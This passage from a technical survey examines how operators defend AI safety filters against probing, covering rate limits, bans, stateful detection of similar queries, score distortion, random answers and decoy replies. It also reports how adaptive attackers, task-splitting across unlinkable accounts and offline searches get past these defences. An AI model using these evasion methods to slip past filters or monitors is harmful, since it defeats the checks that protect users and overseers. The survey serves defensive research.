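Outsiders can't recover the complete rules when they are stored on the operator's server. Citizen Lab points out that the results of testing a sample depend on how much the sample overlaps with the real list. The rules also change. WeChat blocked the name Falun Gong in one-to-one chat in June 2016 and allowed it in August. In the South China Morning Post's *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China*, a Citizen Lab researcher says that some keywords stay on the list for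 days and others for months. A block can also continue after its rule is removed. In May 2019, WeChat's one-to-one chat allowed new copies of the famous photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square but still blocked an old file of it, apparently because the file's fingerprint had stayed in the index.

The operator's reasons are even harder to learn than its rules. The South China Morning Post reported that it was unclear whether the government had ordered the coronavirus blocks or WeChat had chosen them. Citizen Lab's researchers thought the company might have overblocked to avoid official reprimands. Citizen Lab also found that Qzone often blocked every picture from a censored article, including harmless ones, and suggested that Tencent collects its banned images from such articles. That would explain some of the stranger blocks, but only Tencent could confirm it.

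Auditing a chatbot takes more repetition, because its answers vary and its own refusals can look like blocks. If a filter blocks one version of a question 10% of the time and another version 20% of the time, an auditor would need to try each about 200 times to detect the difference reliably. The operator may also tighten its checks on the account partway through, so the auditor would have to alternate the two versions or spread them over several accounts. The operator might well mistake the use of several accounts for an attack.

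## Rate limits, account bans and detection of similar queries

AISI was exempt from account bans, but ordinary probers are not, so an operator can make their searches slower and more expensive without changing the filter. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from image classifiers. Two studies from 2026 test similar ideas on chatbots, with less encouraging results.

### Four measures

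An operator can use four measures, alone or together.

1. A cap on all queries. The service counts every request from an account and refuses further ones once the count passes a limit for the hour or the day. It doesn't need to judge what any request contains.
2. A cap on flagged queries. The service counts only the requests that the filter blocks or marks. An account that reaches the limit gets a warning, a pause or a human review.
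3. A ban. The service closes the account, usually after repeated flags. The prober can open another one, at the price of whatever the service asks for, such as a phone number or a credit card.
4. Stateful detection, which judges a query together with earlier ones. The service stores a fingerprint of each query (a short numerical summary), compares every new query with the stored fingerprints, and acts on a close match by rejecting the query or banning the account.

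The first three need little more than a counter. The fourth takes more work, but it can react to a run of suspicious queries even if the filter passes all of them.

### Why one cap needs the other

Debenedetti and colleagues counted the flagged queries made by five earlier attacks. Each attack starts from a photograph and searches for a slightly altered version that an image classifier gets wrong, using only the classifier's decisions. The classifier sorted ordinary photographs and had no forbidden category, so the researchers counted a query as flagged when the classifier chose the photograph's correct category. Between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged.

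They then redesigned some of the programs to trigger fewer flags, which cut the number by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The redesigned RayS triggered less than half as many flags and needed only two to three times as many unflagged queries. It also worked against a commercial detector of sexual images. For HopSkipJump, cutting the flags by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 took 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries.

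Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that unflagged queries also use up a prober's resources. Their example is X, formerly Twitter, which limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and, they assume, suspends an account after ten violations. They estimate that the economical version of HopSkipJump can send about a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up ten accounts, and the unflagged ones about 400 if the prober opens a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit.

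The same calculation works for any search. If the prober has to replace an account after *f* flags or *q* queries, whichever comes first, a search that sends *Q* queries, *F* of them flagged, needs roughly the larger of *F*/*f* and *Q*/*q* accounts. The first three rows below use the median counts that Debenedetti and colleagues measured for disguising one photograph. RayS measures the size of a change differently from the other two methods. The last row is Salmani and colleagues' estimate.

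| Search | Flagged queries | All queries | Accounts at 10 flags each | Accounts at 2,400 queries each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 244 | 328 | 25 | 1 |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 1,752 | 96 | 1 |
| Boundary Attack | 3,843 | 4,555 | 385 | 2 |
| Economical search, per 100 flags | 100 | about 1,000,000 | 10 | about 417 |

A prober who ignores flags reaches the flag cap, and one who avoids them reaches the cap on all queries. In the last row's search, 0.01% of queries are flagged, which could easily be a smaller share than an honest customer's.

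The estimate of a million may be too high. Applying the ratios that Debenedetti and colleagues report for HopSkipJump to its median counts gives between 44,000 and 210,000 unflagged queries per hundred flagged. The cap on all queries would still be the tighter limit, requiring 18 to 88 accounts, compared with ten for the limit on flagged queries.

A prober can also wait instead of opening more accounts. Ten accounts at 2,400 queries a day would take about six weeks to send a million queries. The cap still helps, because it gives the operator those six weeks to notice the search or change the filter.

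Salmani and colleagues wrote an attack program to minimise a weighted total of queries and flags, whatever weight a flag is given. In some settings this total was up to 40% lower than with earlier methods. So a prober who can estimate an operator's limits can adapt to them, but only by sending more queries to get fewer flags, or the reverse.

### Banning probers without banning customers

Suppose an operator closes an account at its tenth flag, and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of honest queries at random. An honest customer who sends 1,000 queries gets one flag on average and has about a one in nine million chance of reaching ten. One who sends 10,000 queries gets ten flags on average and is banned about half the time. A prober whose queries are blocked half the time is banned after about 20 queries on average.

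The busy customer risks a wrongful ban because flags never expire. If the operator counted only the flags among an account's latest 1,000 queries, the chance of a wrongful ban over 10,000 queries would fall below one in a thousand, and the prober would still be banned after about 20 queries. A more accurate filter also helps. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's two-stage classifiers with a probe, the customer with 10,000 queries would reach ten flags about 3% of the time, even if flags never expired.

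In practice, though, false flags aren't spread randomly across users. A toxicology teacher or a security engineer may ask borderline questions all day. If the filter wrongly flags 2% of that person's queries, the account reaches ten flags after about 500 queries, and letting flags expire doesn't help. Someone has to look at the account before closing it, which is presumably why OpenAI's guidance on cybersecurity requests mentions warnings and human review before OpenAI revokes access.

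The earlier estimate that a search like AISI's would use up 3,300 accounts assumed a limit of 100 blocks per account. Under the ten-flag rule, it would use up 33,000. Those accounts would cost $330 at one cent each, as much as the queries, or $33,000 at a dollar each. If a chatbot prober could match the best saving measured on images, a factor of 7.3, the number of accounts would fall to about 4,500, but no one has shown that the saving carries over to text.

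All of these figures depend on how much a new account costs and whether the operator can link it to the same person's previous account. By comparing queries, stateful detection partly avoids the need to link accounts.

### Storing and comparing queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first detector of this kind for searches that disguise images. It works in five steps:

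1. A neural network turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, trained so that a picture and its rotated or brightened copy get similar lists.
2. The service saves the list in that account's history.
3. For each new picture, the detector finds the 50 most similar pictures in the history and averages their distances from the new one.
4. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector reports an attack.
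5. The service bans the account and clears its history.

The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the ordinary pictures in their training set would set off the detector. They measured success by the number of accounts a prober would lose before disguising one picture. The original Boundary Attack lost 288 and another program lost 6,377. In both cases that is one detection per 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison.

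Programs adapted to hide the similarity between their queries did better. The best of them succeeded 76% of the time and lost 97 accounts per success. The program that lost the fewest accounts lost 82, but it succeeded only 14% of the time.

Banning accounts at the first detection would penalize honest customers. If the 0.1% false positive rate held in real use, an honest customer who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of losing the account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

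A ban also gives the prober information. Someone can open an account, submit a batch of pictures and see whether the account is banned, which shows whether the detector classifies them as similar. Chen and colleagues calculate that a well-planned test of this kind yields about 5.6 bits per account and takes about 68 queries. They expect that learning the detector this way would still take thousands of accounts. The operator can reduce the leak by delaying bans. If the service closes accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two, each ban reveals at most about 4.4 bits for accounts that send up to a million queries. However, a prober may then get up to twice as many queries out of each account.

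The detector detects searches around one picture, so it misses a prober who doesn't care which picture gets through. The classifier in the experiment was right 92% of the time, so a prober who only wanted some mistake would find one after about 13 unrelated pictures. An abuser with a large collection of banned images and no preference among them could evade the detector in much the same way.

### One store for all accounts

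Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a separate history for each account and clears it after each detection, so a prober who can get new accounts can continue. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Blacklight* and found that the detector caught fewer than 2% of the queries in a search, as expected from one detection per 51 queries, and that persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

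Blacklight, a system for detecting similar queries, keeps one store of image fingerprints for all accounts. To make a fingerprint, it rounds off the picture's pixel values, cuts the picture into overlapping strips, and turns each strip into a code with a one-way function, which is practically impossible to reverse. Fifty of these codes form the fingerprint. Blacklight rejects a query if more than 25 of its codes match those of any one earlier picture from any account. The function includes a secret random value, so an outsider who knows the method still can't predict a picture's fingerprint.

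Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image classifiers against five attacks. It detected four of the attacks after 2 to 7 queries on average, and the Boundary Attack after 19 to 48. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images were flagged. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

Blacklight rejects the queries it detects instead of banning accounts, because a ban does more harm when the detector is wrong and an attacker with spare accounts can ignore it. Rejection needs a detector that catches nearly every attack query, because each one it misses helps the attacker. Blacklight caught more than 95% of the queries from four of the attack programs and between 62% and 95% from the Boundary Attack.

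Li and colleagues suggest emptying the store about once a day because it can't grow forever. A prober could stop after each rejection and resume the next day. With daily resets, the fastest program would then take 1,092 days, or about three years. Opening more accounts wouldn't speed this up, because the store covers all of them.

A shared store compares each picture with everyone else's. On a social network, where thousands of people post the same joke or news photograph within hours, it would reject most of those copies. These tests were unlikely to show this weakness because their ordinary pictures came from research collections, in which near-duplicates are rare. An operator would have to exempt popular pictures or look for other signs of an attacker's search.

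### Attackers who adapt, and detectors that look further back

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers who adapt to the detector can defeat four stateful defences, including Blacklight and the detector of Chen and colleagues, with success rates of up to almost 100%.

The obvious reply is to make the detector more sensitive, so that it acts on looser resemblances. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove that this has a cost. Their argument starts from a detector that flags two queries when their fingerprints are within some distance of each other. If ordinary pictures are on average a distance *M* apart, a generous limit will catch many innocent pairs. Keeping the false-positive rate down to α therefore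 puts a maximum on the limit. A prober whose queries are further apart than that escapes. Write δ for the random change between two of the prober's queries, and *K* for how unevenly the fingerprints represent distances between pictures (*K* = 1 means perfectly evenly). Then

detection rate ≤ probability that |δ| ≤ *K* · *M* / (1 − α).

Lowering α reduces false alarms but also lowers the right-hand side, which is the upper bound on detection. Spreading the queries more widely increases |δ| and lowers this bound too.

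The ceiling does not limit detection of the attacks that Li and colleagues studied. They found that successive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs. With changes that small, |δ| hardly ever reaches *M*, so the theorem allows almost perfect detection. The ceiling starts to matter only when a prober can make queries differ from one another about as much as ordinary pictures do.

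The measurements in the same paper are more worrying for an operator than the theorem. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and another fingerprinting system, PIHA, on up to a million images from each of two datasets. Catching more attack queries meant more false alarms, whatever the threshold. Both systems did much worse on the larger photographs once the prober's changes exceeded a modest size.

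Later detectors use more evidence than one close match. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the earlier ones it most resembles, building a growing network of related queries. A prober tries many variations of one query, moves to a nearby one and repeats, which forms a recognisable pattern in the network. Ordinary queries form only loose clusters. A quick statistical test discards most harmless queries, and a neural network then examines the pattern of the rest.

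Attackers using the adaptive method that had defeated the older systems succeeded 4.08% of the time against the new system, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The new system's false-positive rate was 0.04%. Attackers developed that method against detectors that look for a single close match, so the 4.08% doesn't show how well the new system would resist a method built to hide the pattern of its queries.

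*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) proposes a way to tell attacks from harmless series of similar queries. Consecutive frames from a security camera are nearly identical, so a detector based on similarity alone may mistake them for an attack. Unlike those frames, a prober's queries each depend on the classifier's last answer. The method therefore first finds groups of similar queries and then checks whether the classifier's scores for them are correlated over time. The operator can do this with internal scores that the user never sees.

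They report detecting up to 100% of attack sequences with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an existing system. At a 6% rate, 10,000 sequences that include ten attacks would produce about 600 false alarms. That may be acceptable for choosing which accounts to review, but it's far too many for automatic bans.

### Chatbots and accounts that nobody can link

Image detectors rely on a search producing many similar pictures. A search for one text that passes a chatbot's filter probably also produces many similar queries, since AISI's program kept altering the same text. An attacker can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions for a chatbot and put the answers together elsewhere. The questions needn't resemble each other, and none has to be blocked, so neither fingerprinting the wording nor capping flagged queries helps.

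Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built *TwinGate* to detect these split tasks without account information. The system uses two language encoders, models that turn text into lists of numbers. They trained one to give similar lists to questions from the same harmful task, even when the questions look very different. They left the other unchanged, and it keeps the system from treating everyone who asks about a subject as part of one attack. On a collection of 3.62 million requests, TwinGate recognised more than 76% of harmful tasks with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. In simulations of attackers who adapted to it, 18% succeeded.

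Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the earlier study, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They assume that the attacker can send each question from an account that the service can't connect to the others. They built 91 programming tasks that chatbots refuse to do, split them into 365 pieces, and collected 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. They required a defence to refuse at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten defences they tested either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that the defences had not seen before, the attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

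A simple calculation shows why the limits are hard to meet. If the attacker's questions look just like honest ones, a defence that refuses 1% of honest questions will also refuse about 1% of the attacker's. Each task has about four pieces, so all of them get through 96% of the time, and nearly always if the attacker can retry a refused piece once.

A service can defend itself better when honest customers have established accounts and attackers use new ones, because it can treat new accounts more strictly. Sun and colleagues prove that this can work against an attacker who makes a single, fixed attempt. The advantage disappears once the attacker can retry and learn from block decisions. In one experiment, an attacker with a fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, while one that adapted using only the pass-or-block answers succeeded 99.4%.

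The result doesn't apply directly to a search like AISI's. Thousands of variations on one text are suspicious whoever sends them, and a store shared by all accounts can link them without knowing who is behind each account. Split tasks leave no such link, and for those Sun and colleagues conclude that an operator needs something beyond the requests, such as reliable evidence of identity, a cost for opening new accounts or control over how people use the answers.

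### Searches that the operator never sees

None of these measures can detect a search on the prober's own computer. Chen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same public pictures as the original and used it to disguise images. Depending on the method, between 19% and 74% of the disguised images also fooled the original classifier, which had received no attack queries.

Special training on such images cut this to between 1% and 16%, but the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. The test favoured the attacker, because someone copying a commercial filter doesn't have its training data and must query the filter first. Hooda and colleagues cite a detector that forced attackers to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

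Malware writers also need private tests. A criminal who checks a new virus on an ordinary scanning website risks handing a sample to the antivirus companies. Scan4You offered to run files through many antivirus programs without reporting the results to those companies. In 2018 a US court sentenced one of the people behind it, Ruslans Bondars, to 14 years in prison. AVCheck provided a similar service until US, Dutch and Finnish authorities took it offline in May 2025.

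Antivirus programs run on customers' computers, so anyone could assemble such a service from ordinary copies of them. Filters that developers publish for download, such as Stable Diffusion's, are just as easy to obtain, but the filters of hosted chatbots are not.

### Privacy and outside research

Stateful detection requires a record of what people send, and Chen and colleagues note that storing queries for longer than necessary is a privacy risk. With their method, an operator can store fingerprints instead of the pictures themselves, and the fingerprints of 10.8 million pictures take up about 5.5 gigabytes. Blacklight's one-way codes reveal even less, and the operator can delete them every day, but catching a slow search requires keeping records for longer. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, a prober who waits out each detection would need more than a year with the best program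 that Chen and colleagues tested. Keeping them for only one day would cut that to about three months.

Text is more sensitive than most pictures, and a detector that looks for a shared purpose across queries has to analyze what the text means. Sun and colleagues point out that strong identity checks, which link accounts to people, also make a service less private and shut some people out. Someone asking about an illness, or writing from a country that censors its citizens, may have good reason not to show a passport.

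Limits meant to stop attackers also hinder people who test filters in the public interest, as when Tencent's bans hindered Citizen Lab. Suppose an auditor sends two versions of a question 200 times each, and the filter blocks 10% of one and 20% of the other. The auditor would collect about 60 flags and lose six accounts under a rule that bans an account after ten flags. Any detector of similar queries would also treat the 200 copies of each version as an attacker's search.

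In 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed a safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith and follow published rules for reporting what they find. Outside bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't exclude its critics.

An exemption from bans is valuable to an attacker too, so the operator has to know who holds one and still watch what the account does. The operator can still cap all queries from exempt researchers. At 2,400 queries a day, the auditor's 400 questions would take a few hours, and a search as long as AISI's would take about nine months.

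## Changing what the filter's answer reveals

Query caps and account bans limit how many answers a prober can collect. An operator can also make each answer less informative, which affects every prober, even one whose accounts the operator can't link. The mildest measure hides the filter's scores, and the most drastic one sends the prober a fake answer. Honest users usually lose something too, because the operator can't reliably tell them from probers.

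### Withholding and distorting scores

An operator can show users the block decision but hide the score behind it. Probers then have only hard-label feedback, which usually makes a search longer. Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks on language models took about ten times as many queries without scores as with them. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on image classifiers also typically need fewer queries, and succeed more often, when they use scores. Hiding scores also blocks the method Hughes and colleagues used to find out whose conversations trained a classifier, because it compares probabilities.

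Hiding the filter's score doesn't stop a determined attacker, since AISI's program got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters using only block decisions. It also deprives honest developers of useful information. A developer whose harmless request is blocked could use the score to see whether it was only just over the limit, and so decide whether to reword it or complain.

Other settings can reveal the hidden score. Plaud and colleagues point out that some language-model services let a customer add a fixed amount to the score of a chosen word before the model picks its answer. When the model is answering a yes-or-no question, this effectively lets the customer choose the threshold. An operator who builds a filter from such a model has to lock that setting as well as hide the scores.

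Some services return scores because their customers want them. Two papers from 2026 propose distorting these scores for classifiers that sort photographs into many categories. The attacker tracks the margin, which is the original top category's score minus the highest other score, and keeps any small change to the picture that lowers it. When the margin falls below zero, the classifier's answer changes.

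An earlier defence called AAA reported a margin that mostly rose when the real one fell, so attackers only had to reverse their rule. A later version mixed rising and falling stretches. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, weakened that one too, with an attacker who changes direction whenever progress stops. Their own defence divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ. If the real margin lies a distance *u* above the bottom *b* of its interval, the service reports one of two numbers:

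- upper value: *b* + *h*τ + (1 − *h*)*u*
- lower value: *b* + *h*τ − *hu*

Here *h* is a constant between 0 and 1, and narrow strips of each interval alternate between the two formulas. Take τ = 6 and *h* = 0.3, and suppose a change to the picture lowers the real margin from 3 to 2. The reported margin falls from 3.9 to 3.2 if both values come from the upper formula, but rises from 0.9 to 1.2 if both come from the lower one. The attacker can't see which formula produced a number, so they can't tell whether the change helped.

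Fu and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly, allowing the attacker 2,500 queries per photograph. The table gives the share that one of the three classifiers still labelled correctly after the attack. The last column shows the attacker's best result from four search tactics.

| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Best of four tactics |
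|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Random noise added to the picture | 95.7% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| AAA, first version | 100% | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| AAA, later version | 100% | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 76.4% | 66.3% |

Dashed Line Defense held up best, although attackers still got about a third of the photographs past it. The first version of AAA did even better against the standard attack but failed when the attacker adapted, so a defence's result against attackers who don't know about it is weak evidence of how well it works.

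Javeri and colleagues work out which small changes to the picture would lower the real margin, then adjust the reported probabilities so that an attacker would infer a different direction. The adjustment stays within a fixed limit and never changes the top category. It uses no randomness, so an attacker can't remove it by averaging repeated answers. They report that it protects against four attacks better than earlier defences do, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

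Neither defence solves the problem when a filter reveals only whether it passed or blocked an input. Both leave the classifier's final answer unchanged, so ordinary accuracy doesn't suffer, but a safety filter's final answer is the block decision. Fu and colleagues say that their method neither helps nor harms against attacks that see only the label. An operator who can withhold scores has little reason to distort them. Distortion might suit a service like Gemini's, which gives developers ratings, but those developers would then set their thresholds using distorted ratings.

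### One message for every refusal

Many operators report which rule a request broke. If a filter blocks half of a prober's queries and names one of four equally likely categories with each block, an answer carries two bits on average. If the filter gives the same message for every block, an answer carries one bit. The reduction is often smaller in practice, because a prober asking about weapons already knows which rule is likely to apply.

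A uniform message gives a prober less information when it also covers the model's own refusals. A forbidden request may fail at the input filter, the model or the output filter, and a prober who can tell which one stopped it can work on each separately. AISI did this when it used a simple human-written jailbreak for the model and its program for the filter. If every failure looked the same, a prober would not know which part of the attack to change. None of the attack studies described so far compared the same filter with uniform and detailed messages, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

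Even when block messages are worded identically, timing can reveal which filter acted, because an input filter can respond before the model has written anything, while an output filter may stop an answer halfway. Billing can also reveal the category of a block. If an operator hid the category but copied Anthropic's practice of charging for biology blocks and not for cyber blocks, users could tell the two apart from their bills.

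Valve, which runs the Steam game store, keeps this kind of secret about VAC, its system for detecting cheating software on the computers of people who play on protected servers. Valve's *I've been VAC banned* says the company has detailed records of each ban but won't name the program it detected, because "releasing this information would only benefit cheat developers." Players can't appeal, though Valve says it automatically removes bans that turn out to be wrong.

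This approach hurts players who didn't cheat. *Valve Anti-Cheat*, a page on the Valve-hosted wiki Valve Developer Community, mentions wrongful bans caused by recording software and by game files that an update had changed. A wrongly banned player doesn't know which program to remove. The developer with the French instruction at least knew what to report, because the block came with a category and severity.

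### Repeating the first answer

An operator could use the similarity matching described in the previous section to detect near-identical queries and give each new version the same answer as the first. If 1,000 such queries all receive one stored decision, the prober learns at most one bit from them and has to make a larger change to learn more.

Storing the block would also stop people from retrying a prompt until the output filter happens to pass an answer, because the second attempt would fail as well.

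Storing passes is dangerous, though. A prober could send a harmless request, then change one word to make it harmful and receive the stored pass. The operator can safely reuse only blocks, which are the answers honest users most want to change. Microsoft and Google both suggest rewording a blocked prompt, which would no longer help if the filter treated the new wording as the old request. If all accounts share the store, one person's wrongful block can also affect others who ask similar questions.

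Stored decisions can also become outdated. WeChat's index of banned files apparently kept an old picture blocked after the service had begun to allow new copies. Operators need to delete stored decisions when the rules change.

Blacklight, which rejects near-duplicate queries, is the closest tested equivalent to reusing stored answers for similar requests. Attackers later adapted to Blacklight and defeated it, and stored answers would have the same weakness. With text, the operator also has to decide how similar two requests must be to get the same answer, and a single word can separate a question about treating poisoning from one about causing it.

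### Random answers

Suppose the operator reverses a random fraction *e* of the filter's decisions before showing them. The prober sees one bit per query but doesn't know whether the operator flipped it, and that uncertainty amounts to *h*(*e*) bits, where *h* is the entropy function from the earlier section on query counts. Each answer can therefore carry at most

1 − *h*(*e*) bits.

At *e* = 0.1 the limit is 0.53 bits, so a search that made perfect use of every answer would take about 1.9 times as many queries. A prober can also use a cruder method, sending each query several times and taking the majority answer. The table's last column gives the number of repeats needed to keep the chance of a wrong majority at or below 1%.

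| Share of answers flipped | Most bits per answer | Minimum slowdown | Repeats for a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 times | 5 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 times | 13 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 times | 31 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 times | about 130 |

Repeats work so well because the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as their number grows. After *n* repeats, it is at most exp(−2*n*(½ − *e*)²). For 25 repeats at *e* = 0.2, this bound is about 1%, and the exact chance is 0.04%.

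AISI's search cost $330 in queries against Anthropic's filter. If the slowdowns carried over directly, flipping 10% of the answers would raise that to at least $620, and a majority vote at 20% would raise it to about $4,300. Both sums are small compared with the probable cost of replacement accounts, but the extra queries would give a monitor more to notice.

Repeating a query only helps if the noise is fresh each time. An operator can fix the noise to the input, for instance by computing the flip from the text and a secret key, so that the same query always gets the same answer. Sending it 25 times then reveals nothing new. But a prober can send 25 slightly different versions, each with its own flip, and average the answers. To prevent this, the operator would have to give similar queries the same flip, which brings back the problem of deciding what counts as similar.

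Flipping blocks to passes is a poor idea for a safety filter. If the operator flips 10% of blocks, someone who keeps trying different forbidden requests gets one through after about ten attempts on average. Fixing the noise for each request makes this worse, because a request that passes by luck will keep passing.

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook tested its abuse classifiers by deliberately letting some flagged actions through for a small group of users. The company could then check, for example, whether people really rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labelled unwanted. Unwanted friend requests do little damage, but the same experiment with weapons questions would give real answers to some of the people asking them.

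The operator can change some passes to blocks but leave every block in place, which releases nothing harmful but refuses honest users. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers with a probe refuse about 0.05% of real traffic, and flipping 10% of passes would refuse about 200 times as many people. If the operator limited the extra refusals to another 0.05% of traffic, the filter's answer to a query with an even chance of passing would still carry 0.997 bits of information, so the prober would hardly notice.

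One-sided noise is also easier to remove. If the filter never passes a forbidden query, a single pass proves that the query is allowed. When the operator flips 20% of passes to blocks, an allowed query has less than a 1% chance of being blocked three times in a row. If flips go both ways, it takes 13 tries to get the error rate that low.

An operator might shift the threshold *t* slightly at random for each query, which would add noise only near the boundary. Clearly harmless requests would still pass, and most honest users would see no difference, but people with borderline questions would get unpredictable answers.

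But a moving threshold can give a prober more information than a fixed one. A fixed threshold blocks a query just over the line and one far over it every time. With a moving threshold, the first passes occasionally and the second never does, so the pass rate shows how close a query is to the line. This turns hard-label feedback into a rough form of score feedback. Measuring the pass rate takes many repeats of each query, but a prober with enough accounts could do it.

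Fu and colleagues' table includes the nearest measured example, random noise added to the picture before classification. The noise raised the share of photographs that survived the standard attack, which used the classifier's scores, from 3.1% to 53.8%, and it changed the classifier's answer on 4.3% of unattacked photographs. It is unclear whether randomness would also help against attackers who use only block decisions on text, because the strongest test so far, by Davies and colleagues, did not include filters whose decisions vary a lot at random.

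### Delaying the consequences

A delayed answer makes the prober wait before choosing the next query. Suppose a boundary lies at one of 1,000 places along a row of inputs and each answer takes a week to arrive. A prober who sends one query at a time needs ten weeks. One who sends 31 evenly spaced queries at once can narrow the boundary to about 32 places in the first week and find it in the second. One who sends 999 queries at once can find it in a week. In general, *m* queries in each of *r* rounds can distinguish (*m* + 1)<sup>*r*</sup> places, so a delay mainly slows probers who can't send queries in parallel.

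Valve delays its bans for this reason. An older version of its documentation for game makers, *Goals and methodology*, says one aim of VAC is to make it hard for cheaters to know whether the system is detecting a particular cheat. VAC marks an account when it finds a cheat and enforces the ban a few days later. The wiki page adds that waiting lets Valve catch more cheaters, because people keep using a program they think is safe. Valve also lets game makers delay the bans they request.

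Stein and colleagues describe abuse on Facebook as a cycle with four phases. An attack starts, Facebook detects it and prepares a response, the response takes effect, and the attacker eventually notices and changes method. The attacker does damage during the first two phases, so Facebook tried to shorten those and lengthen the other two. Attackers take longer to notice a hidden response. Facebook also preferred to detect attacks by features that were harder for attackers to change, such as their internet addresses, rather than by the wording of their messages.

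Stein and colleagues put deploying a filter quickly ahead of making it more accurate. They prefer a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 people, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Some responses could be delayed or sent in batches, but many checks had to finish while the user was acting, and Facebook kept those under 50 milliseconds.

A chatbot operator has less room for delay. A cheater who plays for three more days annoys other players, but someone who receives weapons instructions keeps them after the account closes. The filter must therefore block at once, which leaves its decision visible. The operator can still delay the account penalty so that the prober can't work out which queries led to it. Chen and colleagues suggested this delay for their detector of similar pictures. However, a prober limited to 2,400 queries a day could send up to 7,200 more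 during a three-day delay.

Delay also makes wrongful bans harder to understand, because a player who did nothing wrong has little chance of working out what triggered a ban that may come days after its cause. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* reported in January 2026 that some Counter-Strike 2 players said Valve had banned them unfairly. One of them, Timur Aisin, had helped create a map that the game had just added, and Valve banned him during a match on it. PCGamesN couldn't confirm that any of the bans were mistakes, and Valve had not commented.

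### Switching to a weaker model

A service can pass a suspicious request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The user still gets an answer, and the operator relies on the weaker model lacking the knowledge to help much with the forbidden task. The weaker model normally has its own refusal training.

Anthropic tells users when it makes such a switch, which gives a prober the same bit of information as a block would. So this measure does little to hide the filter's boundary.

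Its advantage is that false positives harm honest users less. A biology student whose question triggers the filter by accident gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so the operator can set a stricter threshold. That moves the boundary further from the truly harmful requests, and a prober has to disguise one of them better to get it through.

A silent switch would reveal less, since the prober would have to judge from the answer which model wrote it. But the answer's speed and quality might reveal the switch, and honest customers would unknowingly pay for one model and receive another. A developer could spend days looking for a bug when only the model had changed, and a researcher comparing models could publish wrong results.

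### Harmless decoys

The most deceptive response is to make a block look like a success. Facebook did this to people it suspected of phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up their passwords. A suspected phisher could still see the messages, but Stein and colleagues write that nobody else could, including the intended victim. This defeats an attacker who checks only from the sending account. WeChat's silent censorship works the same way, and Citizen Lab got round it by using a second account.

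A chatbot user gets the answer directly, so there is no separate recipient to check with. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, therefore send the attacker a fake answer. Their system, ProAct, first checks whether the chatbot has refused a request. If it has, a second model receives only a short summary of the subject and writes a harmful-looking answer that contains no real help, often a string of symbols presented as encoded instructions. A third model judges whether the answer is convincing and sends it back for improvement if not.

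The method targets automated attacks that use a language model as a judge. The attack program rewrites its request until the judge classifies an answer as harmful, then stops. If the judge misclassifies a decoy as harmful, the search ends without a useful answer.

Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals help these programs. They ran one against an input filter and found that 12% of the attacks had succeeded at the first step, 36% by the third and all by the fifth. However, they describe these as the successful attacks, so one would expect the total to reach 100%. The rise also doesn't show that the refusals guided the program, since more attempts would raise the total anyway.

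The main experiment covered four attack programs, six chatbots and four collections of harmful requests, 96 combinations in all. With decoys, the attack success rate fell below 5% in 48 of them. The largest drop was from 94% to zero. The strongest program, which holds a whole conversation with the chatbot, was harder to stop. In one combination, its success rate fell only from 97% to 78%.

Decoys helped less when the chatbot already had a good output filter. They cut the success rate by 11.6 percentage points on average, compared with 56.8 points for the same chatbot with no other defence. With both defences in place, the conversational program succeeded at most 2% of the time, but another program still succeeded in 30% to 41% of cases.

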